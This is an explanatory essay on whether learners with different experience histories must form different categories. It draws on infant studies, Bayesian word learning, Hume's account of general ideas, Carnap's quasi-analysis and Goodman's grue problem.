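# Must Different Experience Produce Different Categories?

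## The question and the terms it needs

Categorization means sorting things into kinds, and people learn much of it from examples. A child learns which animals to call dogs by meeting some dogs and hearing the word. No two children meet exactly the same dogs, and some people conclude that no two children form exactly the same category. The question is whether that conclusion follows, and it applies to any person, animal or computer program that learns categories from examples.

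Ruth and Karl are three years old. Ruth has heard only three animals called dogs, and all were Dalmatians, one belonging to her family and two in the park. Karl has also heard three animals called dogs, but his were a terrier, a Labrador and the neighbours' mutt. An adult shows both children photographs of six new animals (a Dalmatian, a basset hound, a Chihuahua, a wolf, a fox and a cat) and asks which ones are dogs. Must Ruth and Karl disagree about at least one animal, whether or not it is among these six? If they would agree about every animal, could "dog" still mean something different to each of them?

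A few objects make up most of a small child's experience of a category. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a diary study in which the psychologist Carolyn Mervis tracked what her one-year-old son saw and heard named. Three objects dominated his experience of "ducks": a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck Pez dispenser. Ramirez and colleagues then measured such patterns with head-mounted cameras worn by 14 infants over 87 mealtimes. For eight everyday categories, such as cups and chairs, one object accounted on average for 48% of an infant's sightings of the category, and three objects for 78%.

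Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, ran an object detector over 868 hours of home video from 31 young children and found that differences between homes drove variation in what the children saw. They call what a child sees its "training data", a phrase from machine learning. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, that children see animals mostly as depictions, so many of a real Ruth's first dogs would probably be pictures. Infants still generalize. Ramirez and colleagues note that infants between 6 and 12 months old look at the right one of two pictures when they hear a common name, even when the object in it is new to them.

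### Terms

A *learner* is anything that forms categories from examples. Ruth and Karl are learners, and so is a program trained on dog photographs. A learner's *experience history* is all the cases it has encountered, with any labels or corrections that came with them. Ruth's includes the three Dalmatians, every cat and squirrel that nobody named for her, and the time she called a pony a dog and her father said no. A program's experience history is its training data.

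A *category* is a group of things that a learner treats as being of one kind. The learner may still be able to tell them apart. Ruth knows her own Dalmatian from the two in the park, but she expects all three to bark. *Categorization and Concepts*, by the psychologists Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, uses the word a little differently, for all the entities that people *appropriately* class as dogs. The word "appropriately" adds a standard of correctness from outside the learner. This report leaves that standard out, so Ruth's and Karl's categories can differ without either child being wrong.

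The *extension* of a category or word is the set of things it applies to. The extension of Ruth's "dog" is every animal she would count as a dog, including those she will never meet. A *partition* is a division of a set of items into groups, with each item in exactly one group. Karl's answers divide the six photographs into two groups, perhaps the Dalmatian, the basset hound and the Chihuahua in one and the wolf, the fox and the cat in the other. If Ruth groups them the same way, the two children share a partition of those six items. They could still disagree about a seventh, such as a coyote, because a partition covers only the items in a particular set.

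Ordinary words fit this definition badly in two ways. First, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that a child's vocabulary as a whole does not partition the world, because the extensions of words overlap. The same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal. We can avoid this problem by taking one word at a time and asking whether it applies to each item. Second, a partition requires a yes or no for every item, but Karl may be unsure about the wolf, and Goldstone and colleagues report that most psychologists who study concept learning doubt that everyday concepts have sharp boundaries.

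The *intension* of a category is the set of features or conditions a learner uses to decide what belongs in it. Ruth might use build and spots, while Karl might use muzzle and bark. Intension and extension do not always match, even within one person. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of whales and dolphins, which people class as mammals despite saying they have many features of fish (they swim, live in the sea and have fins).

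A *concept* is a learner's internal representation of a category and includes more than the category's extension. For Goldstone and colleagues, the concept *dog* is whatever psychological state signifies thoughts of dogs. Karl's concept might include the belief that dogs knock people over, because the neighbours' dog once did, while Ruth's includes the smell of a particular blanket.

Finally, an *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Ruth's three Dalmatians are consistent with "Dalmatians", with "dogs" and with "spotted things". If she groups objects more readily by shape than by colour, as two-year-olds did in an experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum cite,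 she will pass over "spotted things" even though nothing she has met counts against it.

An earlier conference paper by the same pair, Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, put numbers on such a bias. Each candidate extension is a hypothesis *h*, and the learner scores it against the examples *X* by Bayes' rule:

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h)

The prior, p(h), is how much the learner favours *h* before seeing any examples. In the model, more distinct groups get a larger prior. The group of all dogs gets a weight of 0.181, while a less distinct group just below it in the hierarchy of kinds gets 0.028. The factor p(X | h) is the probability of drawing these examples at random from *h*, and it is higher for smaller groups. After one Dalmatian, it is about 4 times as high for "Dalmatians" as for "dogs". After three Dalmatians, that ratio is cubed, to about 65. The bias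 lies partly in the prior and partly in the assumption that whoever supplied the examples picked them at random.

### Three relations between data and categories

People discussing shared categories can easily confuse three different relations, so this section uses some notation to distinguish them. *D* is an experience history, and *f* is the way a learner gets from a history to a category, including the learner's inductive bias. *f(D)* is the category the learner forms from *D*.

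*Underdetermination* means that one body of data is compatible with many different categories. Xu and Tenenbaum use the term for the situation of a child who hears "dog" said of Max, a Dalmatian running by. "Dog" could apply to all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, Max alone, all running things, all dogs except Labradors, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. The example has only one learner, with one history. Underdetermination is a relation between *D* and the categories that fit it, regardless of which one *f* picks out.

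*Data dependence* means that changing a learner's data can change the categories it forms; that is, *f(D)* differs from *f(D′)* for some pair of histories *D* and *D′*. Xu and Tenenbaum produced this in the laboratory. They showed 22 university students examples of a new word, such as "fep", and asked them to find the other feps among 24 pictures. When the three examples were nearly identical, such as three Dalmatians, the students extended the word to only 16% of the other members of the wider everyday category, such as other kinds of dog. When the examples were more varied, such as a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, they extended it to 91%. Both figures average over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The same students saw both kinds of example set, so differences between people cannot explain the result. In a version with toys for three- and four-year-olds, the figures were 6% and 75%.

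After seeing a single Dalmatian, the students extended the word to 76% of the wider kind. Seeing two more Dalmatians made the category narrower, even though they were consistent with the wider one. Tenenbaum and Xu attribute this to the 65-to-1 arithmetic above, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word meant any dog. Spencer, Perone and colleagues attribute it to general processes of attention, memory and visual comparison. On either account, the effect is a case of data dependence.

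Even before they have words, infants form different categories depending on what they have seen. *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* (French, Mareschal and colleagues, 2004) reports work with babies of three to four months, who look longer at what is new to them. In an earlier experiment, babies who had been looking at photographs of cats treated a dog as new, but babies who had been looking at dogs did not treat a cat as new, so their category of dogs included cats. The dogs in those photographs varied more than the cats, and most of the cats' measurements (leg length, ear separation and the like) fell within the dogs' range. French and colleagues therefore chose 18 dogs from similar-looking breeds and 18 cats from very dissimilar ones. With these photographs, the babies' category of cats included dogs, and their category of dogs excluded cats. A small neural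 network with the animals' measurements as its input had predicted this reversal. Ten adults who sorted the new photographs, with no hint of what the categories were, all used "cat" and "dog" and made one error in total across 360 judgements.

In the *many-to-one case*, different histories *D* and *D′* lead to the same category, so *f(D)* equals *f(D′)*. Had Karl met a poodle instead of the terrier, he might have sorted the six photographs exactly as he did. The best-known image of this case is in the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which compares people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the same outline but differently arranged twigs inside. Quine's extreme example is two men, one with normal colour vision and one who cannot tell red from green by hue. Other people approve when either man says "red" while looking at something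 red, and correct him otherwise. The man with normal vision learns to respond to red light. The colour-blind man learns to respond to elaborate combinations of brightness, saturation, shape and setting that admit fire, sunsets and boiled lobsters but exclude grass and unboiled lobsters. Both end up applying "red" to much the same things, by very different intensions.

A learner can face underdetermination without showing any data dependence. An extreme example is a program that counts every four-legged animal as a dog, whatever anyone shows it. Three Dalmatians underdetermine the category for this program as much as for Ruth, since many groupings fit them, but the program forms the same category from every history. Ordinary learners are less rigid, and one learner can show data dependence for one pair of histories and the many-to-one case for another. Comparing two learners adds a complication,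 because each child's category depends on both the child's history and the child's own *f*, and Ruth and Karl may not have the same inductive bias.

### The argument, the reply and what hangs on them

The argument that learners' categories must differ has two premises: learners form their categories by sorting what they have experienced, as David Hume held in the eighteenth century, and no two learners have had the same experience. The conclusion is that no two learners have exactly the same categories.

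The many-to-one reply takes one: different experience histories can lead to the same partition, so different data need not mean different categories.

Which of them is right affects what happens when two people use the same word. Suppose Ruth and Karl, now grown up, see an animal that Karl says is a dog and Ruth says is not. If "dog" has the same extension for both, one of them is mistaken about the animal, and a closer look may settle the matter. But perhaps the animal is a wolf-dog hybrid, and Karl counts hybrids as dogs while Ruth does not. Then they could know everything about it, including its parentage, and still contradict each other because they use the word differently. Agreement can also mislead, since they could both call Dalmatians dogs for forty years before they saw a hybrid and discovered the difference.

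Philosophers call a quarrel of this kind a verbal dispute. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel or passing its front, sides and back, and that once people draw this distinction they have nothing left to dispute. Chalmers thinks a central mark of a verbal dispute is that it ends, or at least should end, once people settle the language. He adds that disputes over words are sometimes important. If a town admits dogs to its park and bans wolves, whether an owner can bring in a hybrid depends on whether the word "dog" applies to it.

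If the argument for inevitable difference holds for extensions, then for any two speakers and any word like "dog", there is some possible animal they would classify differently, however long they have agreed so far. If the reply holds for a given word, two people with quite different pasts can mean the same animals by it, and their disagreements can be about an animal rather than about what the word means.

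Even then their concepts may differ, and people use concepts for more than picking out the right animal. Goldstone and colleagues observe that a short sentence such as "Ed is a football player" conveys a great deal because the hearer fills in the rest from a concept the speaker can count on the hearer to have. When Ruth tells Karl that there is a dog in his garden, he may shut the door because he thinks of the mutt that knocked him down, while she had in mind a dog that would like to come in and sleep by the stove.

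## How raw experience gets grouped: Hume and Carnap

The idea that learners form categories by sorting their own experience owes much to a short section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wanted to know what a person has in mind when they hear a general word. Every dog that Ruth has seen had a definite size and colour, and so does every dog she can picture, yet the word "dog" applies to dogs of all sizes and colours. In the 1920s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out an exact procedure for deriving general qualities from similar experiences. The procedure is simple enough that we can prove that some changes in experience change the categories it produces.

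### Particular ideas and general words

Before Hume, John Locke held that a general word stands for an abstract idea, which contains only what things of a kind have in common. On his account, a person finds out whether a piece of metal is gold by comparing it with the abstract idea of gold, which is yellow, malleable and soluble in aqua regia (Collier 2005, *Hume and cognitive science*). George Berkeley replied that nobody can form such an idea. The idea of a man, for example, has to be the idea of a tall, short or middle-sized man (UC Davis, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*).

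Hume agreed with Berkeley in *Of abstract ideas*. He argued that the length of a line is not separate from the line, so nobody can think of a line that has no particular length. Because he held that every idea is the idea of some particular thing, he had to explain how a particular idea can represent many things.

Hume's explanation starts with a person who notices a resemblance among several objects and gives them all the same name, despite their differences. Repetition turns this into a custom, or habit of mind. Hearing the name then brings back a fully detailed idea of one of the objects and revives the custom, which leaves the person ready to think of any of the others. Hume says these others are present "only in power". When Ruth hears "dog", she may picture her family's Dalmatian, with the two dogs from the park ready to come to mind. The philosopher Don Garrett called the ideas that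 stand ready in this way the "revival set", a term still in use.

The revival set protects people from false generalizations. Suppose someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal. This is true of the triangle pictured, but Hume says that triangles of other shapes "immediately crowd in upon us" and show that the assertion is false. The same picture can also serve for "figure", "regular figure" and "triangle", because each word comes with its own habit. The range of things Ruth is ready to count as dogs therefore fixes the extension of her word "dog", even if she happens to picture a Dalmatian.

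If no counterexample comes to mind, Hume blames an imperfection in the person's faculties. He does not discuss people who have met too few examples. When Ruth says that all dogs have spots, her faculties may be working perfectly, but no plain brown dog comes to mind unless she can imagine a plain brown animal and already counts it as a dog. Karl can see the mistake at once because he has met a Labrador.

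Hume's example of the marble globe shows more directly how experience affects categories. Someone looking at a globe of white marble receives one impression, a white colour arranged in a certain shape, and cannot separate the colour from the shape. Then they see a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble. The white globe resembles the black globe in shape and the white cube in colour, and with practice they learn to attend to either resemblance. According to Hume, if the mind had not noticed such resemblances, it would "never have dream'd" of distinguishing a body's shape from the body itself. It seems to follow that a person who had seen only white globes would not have separate categories for white things and round things.

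### Which resemblances count

Hume's account relies on resemblance, but any two things resemble each other in some respect, if only in being things that Ruth has seen. Her Dalmatian resembles a Chihuahua in having paws, a Friesian cow in being black and white, and the kitchen table in having four legs. Hume's account therefore needs something to select which resemblances count.

Hume saw part of the difficulty. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he grants that people can compare two objects only if they resemble each other to some degree. He adds that a quality shared by a great many things does not lead the mind to any one of them, because it offers too much choice. This would rule out "things that Ruth has seen", but not spots, paws or legs. A list of shared ingredients cannot settle the matter either, since Hume denies that resemblance requires any. He observes that blue is more like green than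 like scarlet, although all three are simple ideas with no separable common part.

Custom may determine which resemblances count, so that Ruth goes by the ones that her past use of the word has made habitual. But custom cannot explain how people first collected things under a name, because it forms only after they have done so, and they collect things, in Hume's words, "with a view to that resemblance" which the things bear to each other. For a small child, other people do much of this collecting, as when Ruth's father told her that the pony was not a dog. To the extent that custom determines which resemblances count for a learner, they depend on that learner's past, whether the custom comes from the child's own sorting or from other people's naming.

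Hume did not draw this conclusion himself. He was explaining how a finite mind can use general words. He said the right ideas come to mind when a person needs them through "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that nobody can explain.

Hume mostly describes what happens when a person hears a word. Collier reverses the account to explain how people sort new things, arguing that they group each one with the instances it most resembles. On this reading, Hume anticipates the exemplar theories of modern psychology, which hold that people store individual examples and assign a new item to the category whose examples have the highest total similarity to it. On such a theory, Karl can compare a Chihuahua with a terrier, but Ruth has only Dalmatians to compare it with.

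The rival theories are closer to Locke and hold that people store a summary, such as an average. Collier describes a 1968 experiment in which Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people to sort dot patterns that were distortions of two prototypes they had never seen. When people were later shown the prototypes, they classified them as efficiently as the patterns they had trained on. Posner and Keele concluded that people had abstracted what the patterns in each class had in common. Exemplar theorists answered that a prototype is easy to classify because it closely resembles so many of the stored patterns. Collier considers the dispute a stalemate. On both theories, the category depends on the learner's past, because even an average depends on the examples that went into it. However, many different sets of examples have the same average.

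Hume expected people to agree, at least roughly. He describes the association of ideas as a "gentle force" that usually prevails, and he thinks it explains why different languages correspond so closely. Nature, he thinks, more or less points out to everyone which simple ideas belong together in a complex one. If the same resemblances stand out to everyone, Ruth and Karl could form the same category from different dogs.

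The marble example suggests that language also helps people agree, because one speaker can tell another which resemblance matters. On Hume's account, someone who asks a friend to consider only the shape of the white globe is asking the friend to keep in mind its resemblance to the black one. But neither consideration guarantees exact agreement. Hume claims only that languages nearly correspond, and he gives no method for working out which groups a particular set of experiences would produce.

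### Carnap's procedure

Carnap, who became a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, did give a method. In *The logical structure of the world* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, he set out to define the concepts of science from one person's experiences and a single relation between them. His basic units were momentary experiences, each including everything the person sees, hears and feels at that moment, and he treated them as having no parts. Gestalt psychologists had persuaded him that people hear a chord before they pick out its notes, so he thought a philosopher should start from whole experiences rather than separate sensations.

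Carnap started with only a list of the pairs of experiences that are similar in some way. The list does not include how they are similar. He called his method for recovering qualities from this list quasi-analysis.

Carnap introduces the method with a puzzle. Each of a number of objects has one or more of five colours. Someone who cannot see the objects has a complete list of the pairs that share at least one colour, and wants to work out which objects have a colour in common. It is no use picking one object and collecting everything paired with it. If the object is red and blue, the collection will include purely red things and purely blue things, which share no colour. Carnap's solution is to look for the largest groups in which every object is paired with every other. He calls such a group a *similarity circle*. A set *C* is a similarity circle if

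1. any two members of *C* are similar, and
2. nothing outside *C* is similar to every member of *C*.

Each circle then stands for a colour. Nobody can tell from the list which circle is red and which is green, so Carnap gives them arbitrary names.

Similarity circles usually do not divide experiences into separate groups, as Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus explain in *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap. Being the same model of car is transitive. If one car is the same model as a second, and the second is the same model as a third, the first is the same model as the third. Sorting cars by model therefore gives groups that do not overlap. Similarity is not transitive. Purple is similar to both red and blue, which may not be similar to each other, so an experience of purple can belong to two circles. This overlap suits Carnap's purpose, because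 one experience can be both blue and warm.

Hume's three stones are a white globe, a black globe and a white cube. If two stones count as similar when they share a colour or a shape, the white globe is similar to both of the others, which are not similar to each other. This gives two circles, one containing the globes and one containing the white stones. These are the two categories that Hume's observer learns to tell apart. Black things and cubes do not get circles of their own until a black cube is added, which brings the total to four.

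But all the stones are marble. If that counts as a similarity, every stone is similar to every other, and the method puts them all in one group. Carnap had noted this limit in a 1923 manuscript, which appeared in English as *Quasi-analysis* (2022). When everything is similar to everything, he wrote, there are "no distinguishing properties" and no order to find. Quasi-analysis therefore does not solve Hume's problem, since somebody or something still has to decide which resemblances go on the list.

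### Missing qualities and false groups

Even with a suitable list, the method can go wrong in two ways, now known as the companionship difficulty and the imperfect community difficulty. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman analysed both in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). This table illustrates them with a few tiny experience histories, in which two experiences are similar if they share at least one quality.

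| History | Experiences | Similarity circles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1: blue; 2: blue, warm; 3: warm | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | finds blue and warm |
| B | 1: blue; 2: blue, warm; 3: blue, warm | {1, 2, 3} | finds blue, misses warm |
| C | 1: blue, warm; 2: warm, loud; 3: blue, loud | {1, 2, 3} | finds a group with no common quality, misses all three qualities |

In history B, experiences 2 and 3 are the warm ones, but they do not form a circle. All three experiences are blue, so experience 1 is similar to both of them, and {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both parts of a larger group. Warmth never occurs without blue, which Goodman called companionship. In history C, experience 1 shares warmth with 2 and blue with 3, while 2 and 3 share loudness. Every pair is similar, but the three have no quality in common, so they form an imperfect community.

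Histories A and B differ only in whether the third experience is blue as well as warm, yet the same *f*, with the same inductive bias, produces two categories from one history and a single category from the other. This proves data dependence for this method. The experiments with babies and students measured a similar effect, but here it follows from the definition of a similarity circle.

Carnap had met both difficulties long before Goodman's book. His example in *Quasi-analysis* has twelve sounds, some single notes and some chords, and he counts two sounds as similar if they share a note. Five of the seven resulting circles correspond to the notes c, d, f, g and a, and two correspond to no note. One of these false groups contains the chords d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a and c-f, in which every pair shares a note but no note is in all four. The note e has no circle. It occurs in three chords (c-e-g,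 c-e and c-e-a), all of which also contain c, so the note c on its own is similar to all three. If the listener heard e by itself once, the three chords and the new sound would form a circle for e.

In the manuscript, Carnap partly remedies the problem of false groups with four requirements. Similar sounds must share at least one label, and dissimilar sounds must share none. Sounds that are similar to exactly the same others must have exactly the same labels, and no label may be superfluous. The last requirement removes both false groups among the twelve sounds, because other circles already account for every pair in them. Del Sordo and Mormann point out in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general* (2022) that the *Aufbau* mentions only two of the four requirements.

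The remedy does not help with history C, where the false group is the only group and the pairs cannot be accounted for without it. It can also remove a real quality if every pair of experiences that share that quality also share something else. It may not give a unique answer either. Carnap says that several analyses are generally possible, and that if none uses fewer labels than the others, the choice makes no difference unless there are reasons from outside the method. Two learners with identical lists could therefore choose different labels. This underdetermination would remain even if they had lived through the same experiences.

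### Whether more experience helps

Carnap thought these difficulties would matter little to someone with enough varied experience. In the colour puzzle, he says, if the colours have no systematic connections, one colour becomes less likely to occur only alongside another as the number of objects grows and the average number of colours per object falls.

Ordinary experience is full of systematic connections between properties. If every dog on Ruth's street is a Dalmatian, a hundred more walks down the street will not separate being a dog from having spots, but one walk past Karl's house might. Similarly, adding a fourth experience, warm but not blue, to history B gives the circles {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, and the method identifies warmth. Adding ten experiences that are both blue and warm instead would still give only one circle.

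A false group is harder to remove. Suppose the learner in history C then has a purely blue experience, a purely warm one and a purely loud one. The method now finds all three qualities, but {1, 2, 3} is still a circle. Leitgeb and Carus give an example with the same structure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Any circle that contains three experiences with nothing in common has no common quality, and some circle will contain those three however many experiences come later. Only an additional rule, such as Carnap's ban on superfluous labels, can remove the false group.

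Leitgeb and Carus also report that theorems Leitgeb proved in 2007 imply that even people with realistic experiences would probably end up with false groups. This counts against Carnap's hope. His argument about colours works best when each object has few colours, but a whole momentary experience has many qualities.

The same theorems show that the method works well on some other material. Bertrand Russell proposed defining a moment of time as a largest possible group of events that all overlap one another in time. False groups do not arise if the events are unbroken stretches of time, because any finite number of such stretches share a moment if each overlaps every other. Colours, sounds and feelings lack this structure.

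Carnap also replied, in a passage Leitgeb and Carus quote, that where quasi-analysis fails, the real process of cognition "would also not lead to normal results". On this view, a person who had never felt warmth without seeing blue would not have a separate category of warm experiences either. Hume said much the same of someone who had never compared a white globe with other stones. The reply is plausible for companionship, since the person has had no chance to tell the two qualities apart. It is less plausible for imperfect communities. For it to hold there, someone who had lived through history C would have to treat three experiences as alike in one respect although no such respect exists.

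No other procedure could solve the problem using Carnap's list alone. Histories B and C have the same list, because all three pairs of experiences are similar in both. A procedure that uses only the list must therefore give the same answer for both. But all three experiences share a quality in B and not in C, so the answer must be wrong for at least one of them. A list of similar threes would not be enough either. If four experiences each have three of four qualities, and each lacks a different one, then any three of the experiences share a quality but all four do not. Their list is the same as the list for four experiences that are all blue. Lists of similar fours, fives or any larger number fail in the same way.

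The many-to-one case also occurs here, since the method forms the same grouping from B and C, which are very different histories. In a more welcome example, a learner who goes through history A twice finds the same two qualities as a learner who goes through it once. Quasi-analysis therefore proves that different experience can lead to different categories, but not that it must.

### Agreement between people, and later repairs

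Comparing two people raises a further problem, because a similarity circle is a set of one person's experiences. Ruth and Karl have no experiences in common, so no circle of hers can be the same set as a circle of his. Carnap nevertheless wanted his definitions to work for everybody. In the 1961 preface to the second edition, he wrote that they should hold regardless of "the accidental selection of his observations", meaning the observations a person happens to have made.

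Carnap's solution was to compare the structure of people's experience and ignore its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* reproduces his comparison with a railway map that shows stations and lines but no names. A traveller could usually identify each station by counting the lines that meet there and the stops between junctions. Similarly, Carnap defined sight as the sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for colour. He believed that no other sense has five. If he was right, Ruth and Karl can both identify sight by this definition, although neither has had the other's experiences.

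Carnap limits this agreement to people with normal senses, which excludes the colour-blind, and to circumstances that are not "particularly unfavorable". He gives companionship as an example of an unfavourable circumstance. He therefore promises agreement only between people whose experience has not misled them in the ways that history B does. Goodman also found that, on the standard definition of dimension Carnap relied on, any finite collection of points has dimension zero, so a person with finitely many experiences could not single out sight by counting dimensions.

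Later philosophers have tried to repair the method. Since the list of similar pairs does not contain enough information, they have to start with more or aim for a weaker result. In *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, Leitgeb (2008) holds that adapting the construction can solve Goodman's difficulties. Carnap wanted a defined term to have the same extension as its definition. Leitgeb requires only that a scientific sentence and its translation be empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same difference to possible experience. The finished version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also starts from a different experiential basis and uses a different notion of dimension. Leitgeb would like the translations to place the same constraints on every person's experience. This is the part most relevant to Ruth and Karl, but the 2008 paper does not cover it.

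In *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis* (1994), Thomas Mormann treats quasi-analysis as a way of representing a structure, much as measurement represents lengths by numbers, and argues that this answers Goodman's objections. The labels succeed if they reproduce the list, so that two experiences share a label exactly when they are similar. By this standard, a single label for all three experiences in history C is not a mistake, because it reproduces every pair. But this defence assumes that the labels only have to reproduce the list. It also does not remove data dependence, since the learner in history A still needs two labels and the learner in history B needs only one, so they have different categories even though neither has made a mistake.

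In the 1961 preface, Carnap calls his reliance on a single relation too artificial and says he would now start with several, such as similarity of colour and nearness in the visual field. Suppose the learner in history B has one list for similarity of colour and another for similarity of temperature. The temperature list pairs experiences 2 and 3 and leaves out 1, so the method finds warmth even though it never occurred without blue. If there is also a list for sound, the method finds all three qualities in history C too. Such a learner depends less on happening to have the right experiences, but it needs a way to tell colour from temperature before it has sorted anything. Quine later argued that people are born with standards of similarity of roughly this kind.

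## Why data alone do not fix a category

Like the learner in Carnap's method, any learner that sorts new things must start with something besides its examples. We can see why by counting the categories that fit a few examples.

### Counting the categories that fit

Suppose animals differ in only three ways. They bark or are silent, they have spots or are plain, and their ears are floppy or upright. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible animals. A category can include or leave out each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories. "Barks" is one, and so is the category that contains only animals 1, 4 and 7 below. Ruth has met five of these animals and knows which of them are dogs.

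| Animal | Voice | Coat | Ears | What Ruth has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | barks | spots | floppy | dog |
| 2 | barks | spots | upright | dog |
| 3 | barks | plain | floppy | not met |
| 4 | barks | plain | upright | not met |
| 5 | silent | spots | floppy | not a dog |
| 6 | silent | spots | upright | not a dog |
| 7 | silent | plain | floppy | not a dog |
| 8 | silent | plain | upright | not met |

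A category fits Ruth's data if it includes animals 1 and 2 and leaves out 5, 6 and 7. Her data don't cover 3, 4 and 8, so 2³ = 8 categories fit. One contains only animals 1 and 2, the animals that bark and have spots. Another adds 3 and 4, so it contains all the animals that bark. An odder one adds only animal 8, which differs from animal 1 in every way.

Animals 3, 4 and 8 each belong to four of these eight categories. If Ruth counted each fitting category as one vote on whether animal 3 is a dog, the result would be a tie. Meeting animal 4 would halve the number of fitting categories, but the votes on 3 and 8 would still be tied. She has to meet all eight animals before only one category fits, and by then she has no new animals left to sort.

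Tom Mitchell used this kind of reasoning in 1980 to argue that a learner without an inductive bias cannot generalize. If a learner treats every possible category as a candidate and has no preference among those that fit, data about some items are never evidence about any other item. Children can sort new animals, so they must have some preference, but the argument does not show what it is.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the count to forty yes-or-no attributes. These give 2⁴⁰ possible items, more than a trillion, and 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ possible categories, a number with about 331 billion digits. A learner without a bias could see a billion of these items and still face a tie on every item it had not seen.

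The task becomes manageable if the learner considers only simple rules. Suppose each rule requires, forbids or ignores each attribute. With three attributes there are 3³ = 27 such rules. Adding the empty category makes 28, out of the original 256. Of Ruth's eight fitting categories, only "barks" and "barks and has spots" are among these 28. With forty attributes there are about 12 quintillion rules, but Yudkowsky points out that 64 examples would be enough to find the right one if each example ruled out half of those remaining.

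The drawback is that this learner can never form the category "barks or has spots", whatever it meets. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because bias rules out far more categories than evidence does. By that count he is right, but the learner still needs the 64 examples to choose among the remaining 12 quintillion rules.

Real learners can go for years without noticing that their data fit more than one rule. Harnad (1987), in *Category Induction and Representation*, describes Russian pickers of wild mushrooms who know an edible kind that is almost identical to a poisonous one, except that the poisonous one has spots. In Russia, "no spots" is a safe rule. Some of the pickers emigrate to the United States, where a poisonous variety has spots that can wash off in the rain. The rules "no spots" and "no spots, and it hasn't rained" had fitted every mushroom they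 met at home equally well. Harnad concludes that all categories are provisional and good enough only for telling apart the confusable things a learner has met so far.

### Why similarity needs weights

Grouping each new animal with the ones it most resembles does not help Ruth if every possible category counts equally as a way things can be alike. A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows this.

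Each of the 256 categories contains both animals 1 and 2, only animal 1, only animal 2, or neither. There are 64 categories of each kind, because the other six animals can be in or out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The same calculation works for any pair, so any two animals share exactly 64 categories, and by this measure animal 1 is as similar to 8 as it is to 2. Watanabe called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

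The theorem is only a count, and Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* identifies two further assumptions behind the absurd conclusion. The first is that every possible predicate, however odd, stands for a genuine property, and the second is that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. If we divide the number of properties two different animals share by the number that at least one of them has, the result is always 64/192, or one third.

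Many philosophers reject the first assumption and recognize fewer properties, but Blumson argues that this often fails. Removing the properties that nothing has makes no difference, because no two actual things shared them. Keeping only complete descriptions, such as "barks, has spots and has floppy ears", is too strict, because then no two different animals share anything. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give some more weight. Philosophers disagree about whether the weights reflect how natural a property is, as David Lewis thought, or how important it is to somebody, as Nelson Goodman thought.

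We could also count only the three attributes in the table. Animals 1 and 2 share two of these, while 1 and 8 share none. But the result depends on which attributes we start with. Call an animal "matched" if it both barks and has spots, or does neither. Voice, ears and whether the animal is matched together identify each of the eight animals, so we can use them instead of the original three. On the original list, animal 1 shares two attributes with 5 and one with 7, but the new list reverses these counts.

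"Matched" seems artificial because we defined it in terms of barking and spots. But someone who started with the new list could define "has spots" as "barks and is matched, or is silent and unmatched". The two definitions are equally complicated, so a learner needs some reason beyond logic to treat spots as the simpler attribute.

### Green and grue

Goodman, who also analysed the faults in Carnap's method, had made a similar point about colour. Olson's *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* defines Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing examined before some future time *t* is grue if and only if it is green, and anything else is grue if and only if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. But if we expect emeralds first examined after *t* to be grue, we expect them to be blue rather than green. No emerald has to change colour, because one first examined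 after *t* could have been blue all along.

Hume asked what reason we have to think that the future will be like the past. Olson explains that Goodman's problem remains even if we assume it will be, because we still need to know what it means for the future to be like the past. Goodman's example shows that we can't use the rule "expect more of the same" until we decide what counts as the same, though it gives no reason to expect blue emeralds.

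People often object that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Goodman replies with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

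Norton argues in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new* that the symmetry between grue and green undermines Goodman's argument. In physics, two perfectly symmetrical descriptions usually describe the same facts. If that is also true here, the grue speaker and the green speaker do not make rival predictions. Norton accepts that a past pattern can continue in many ways, but this problem was familiar long before Goodman.

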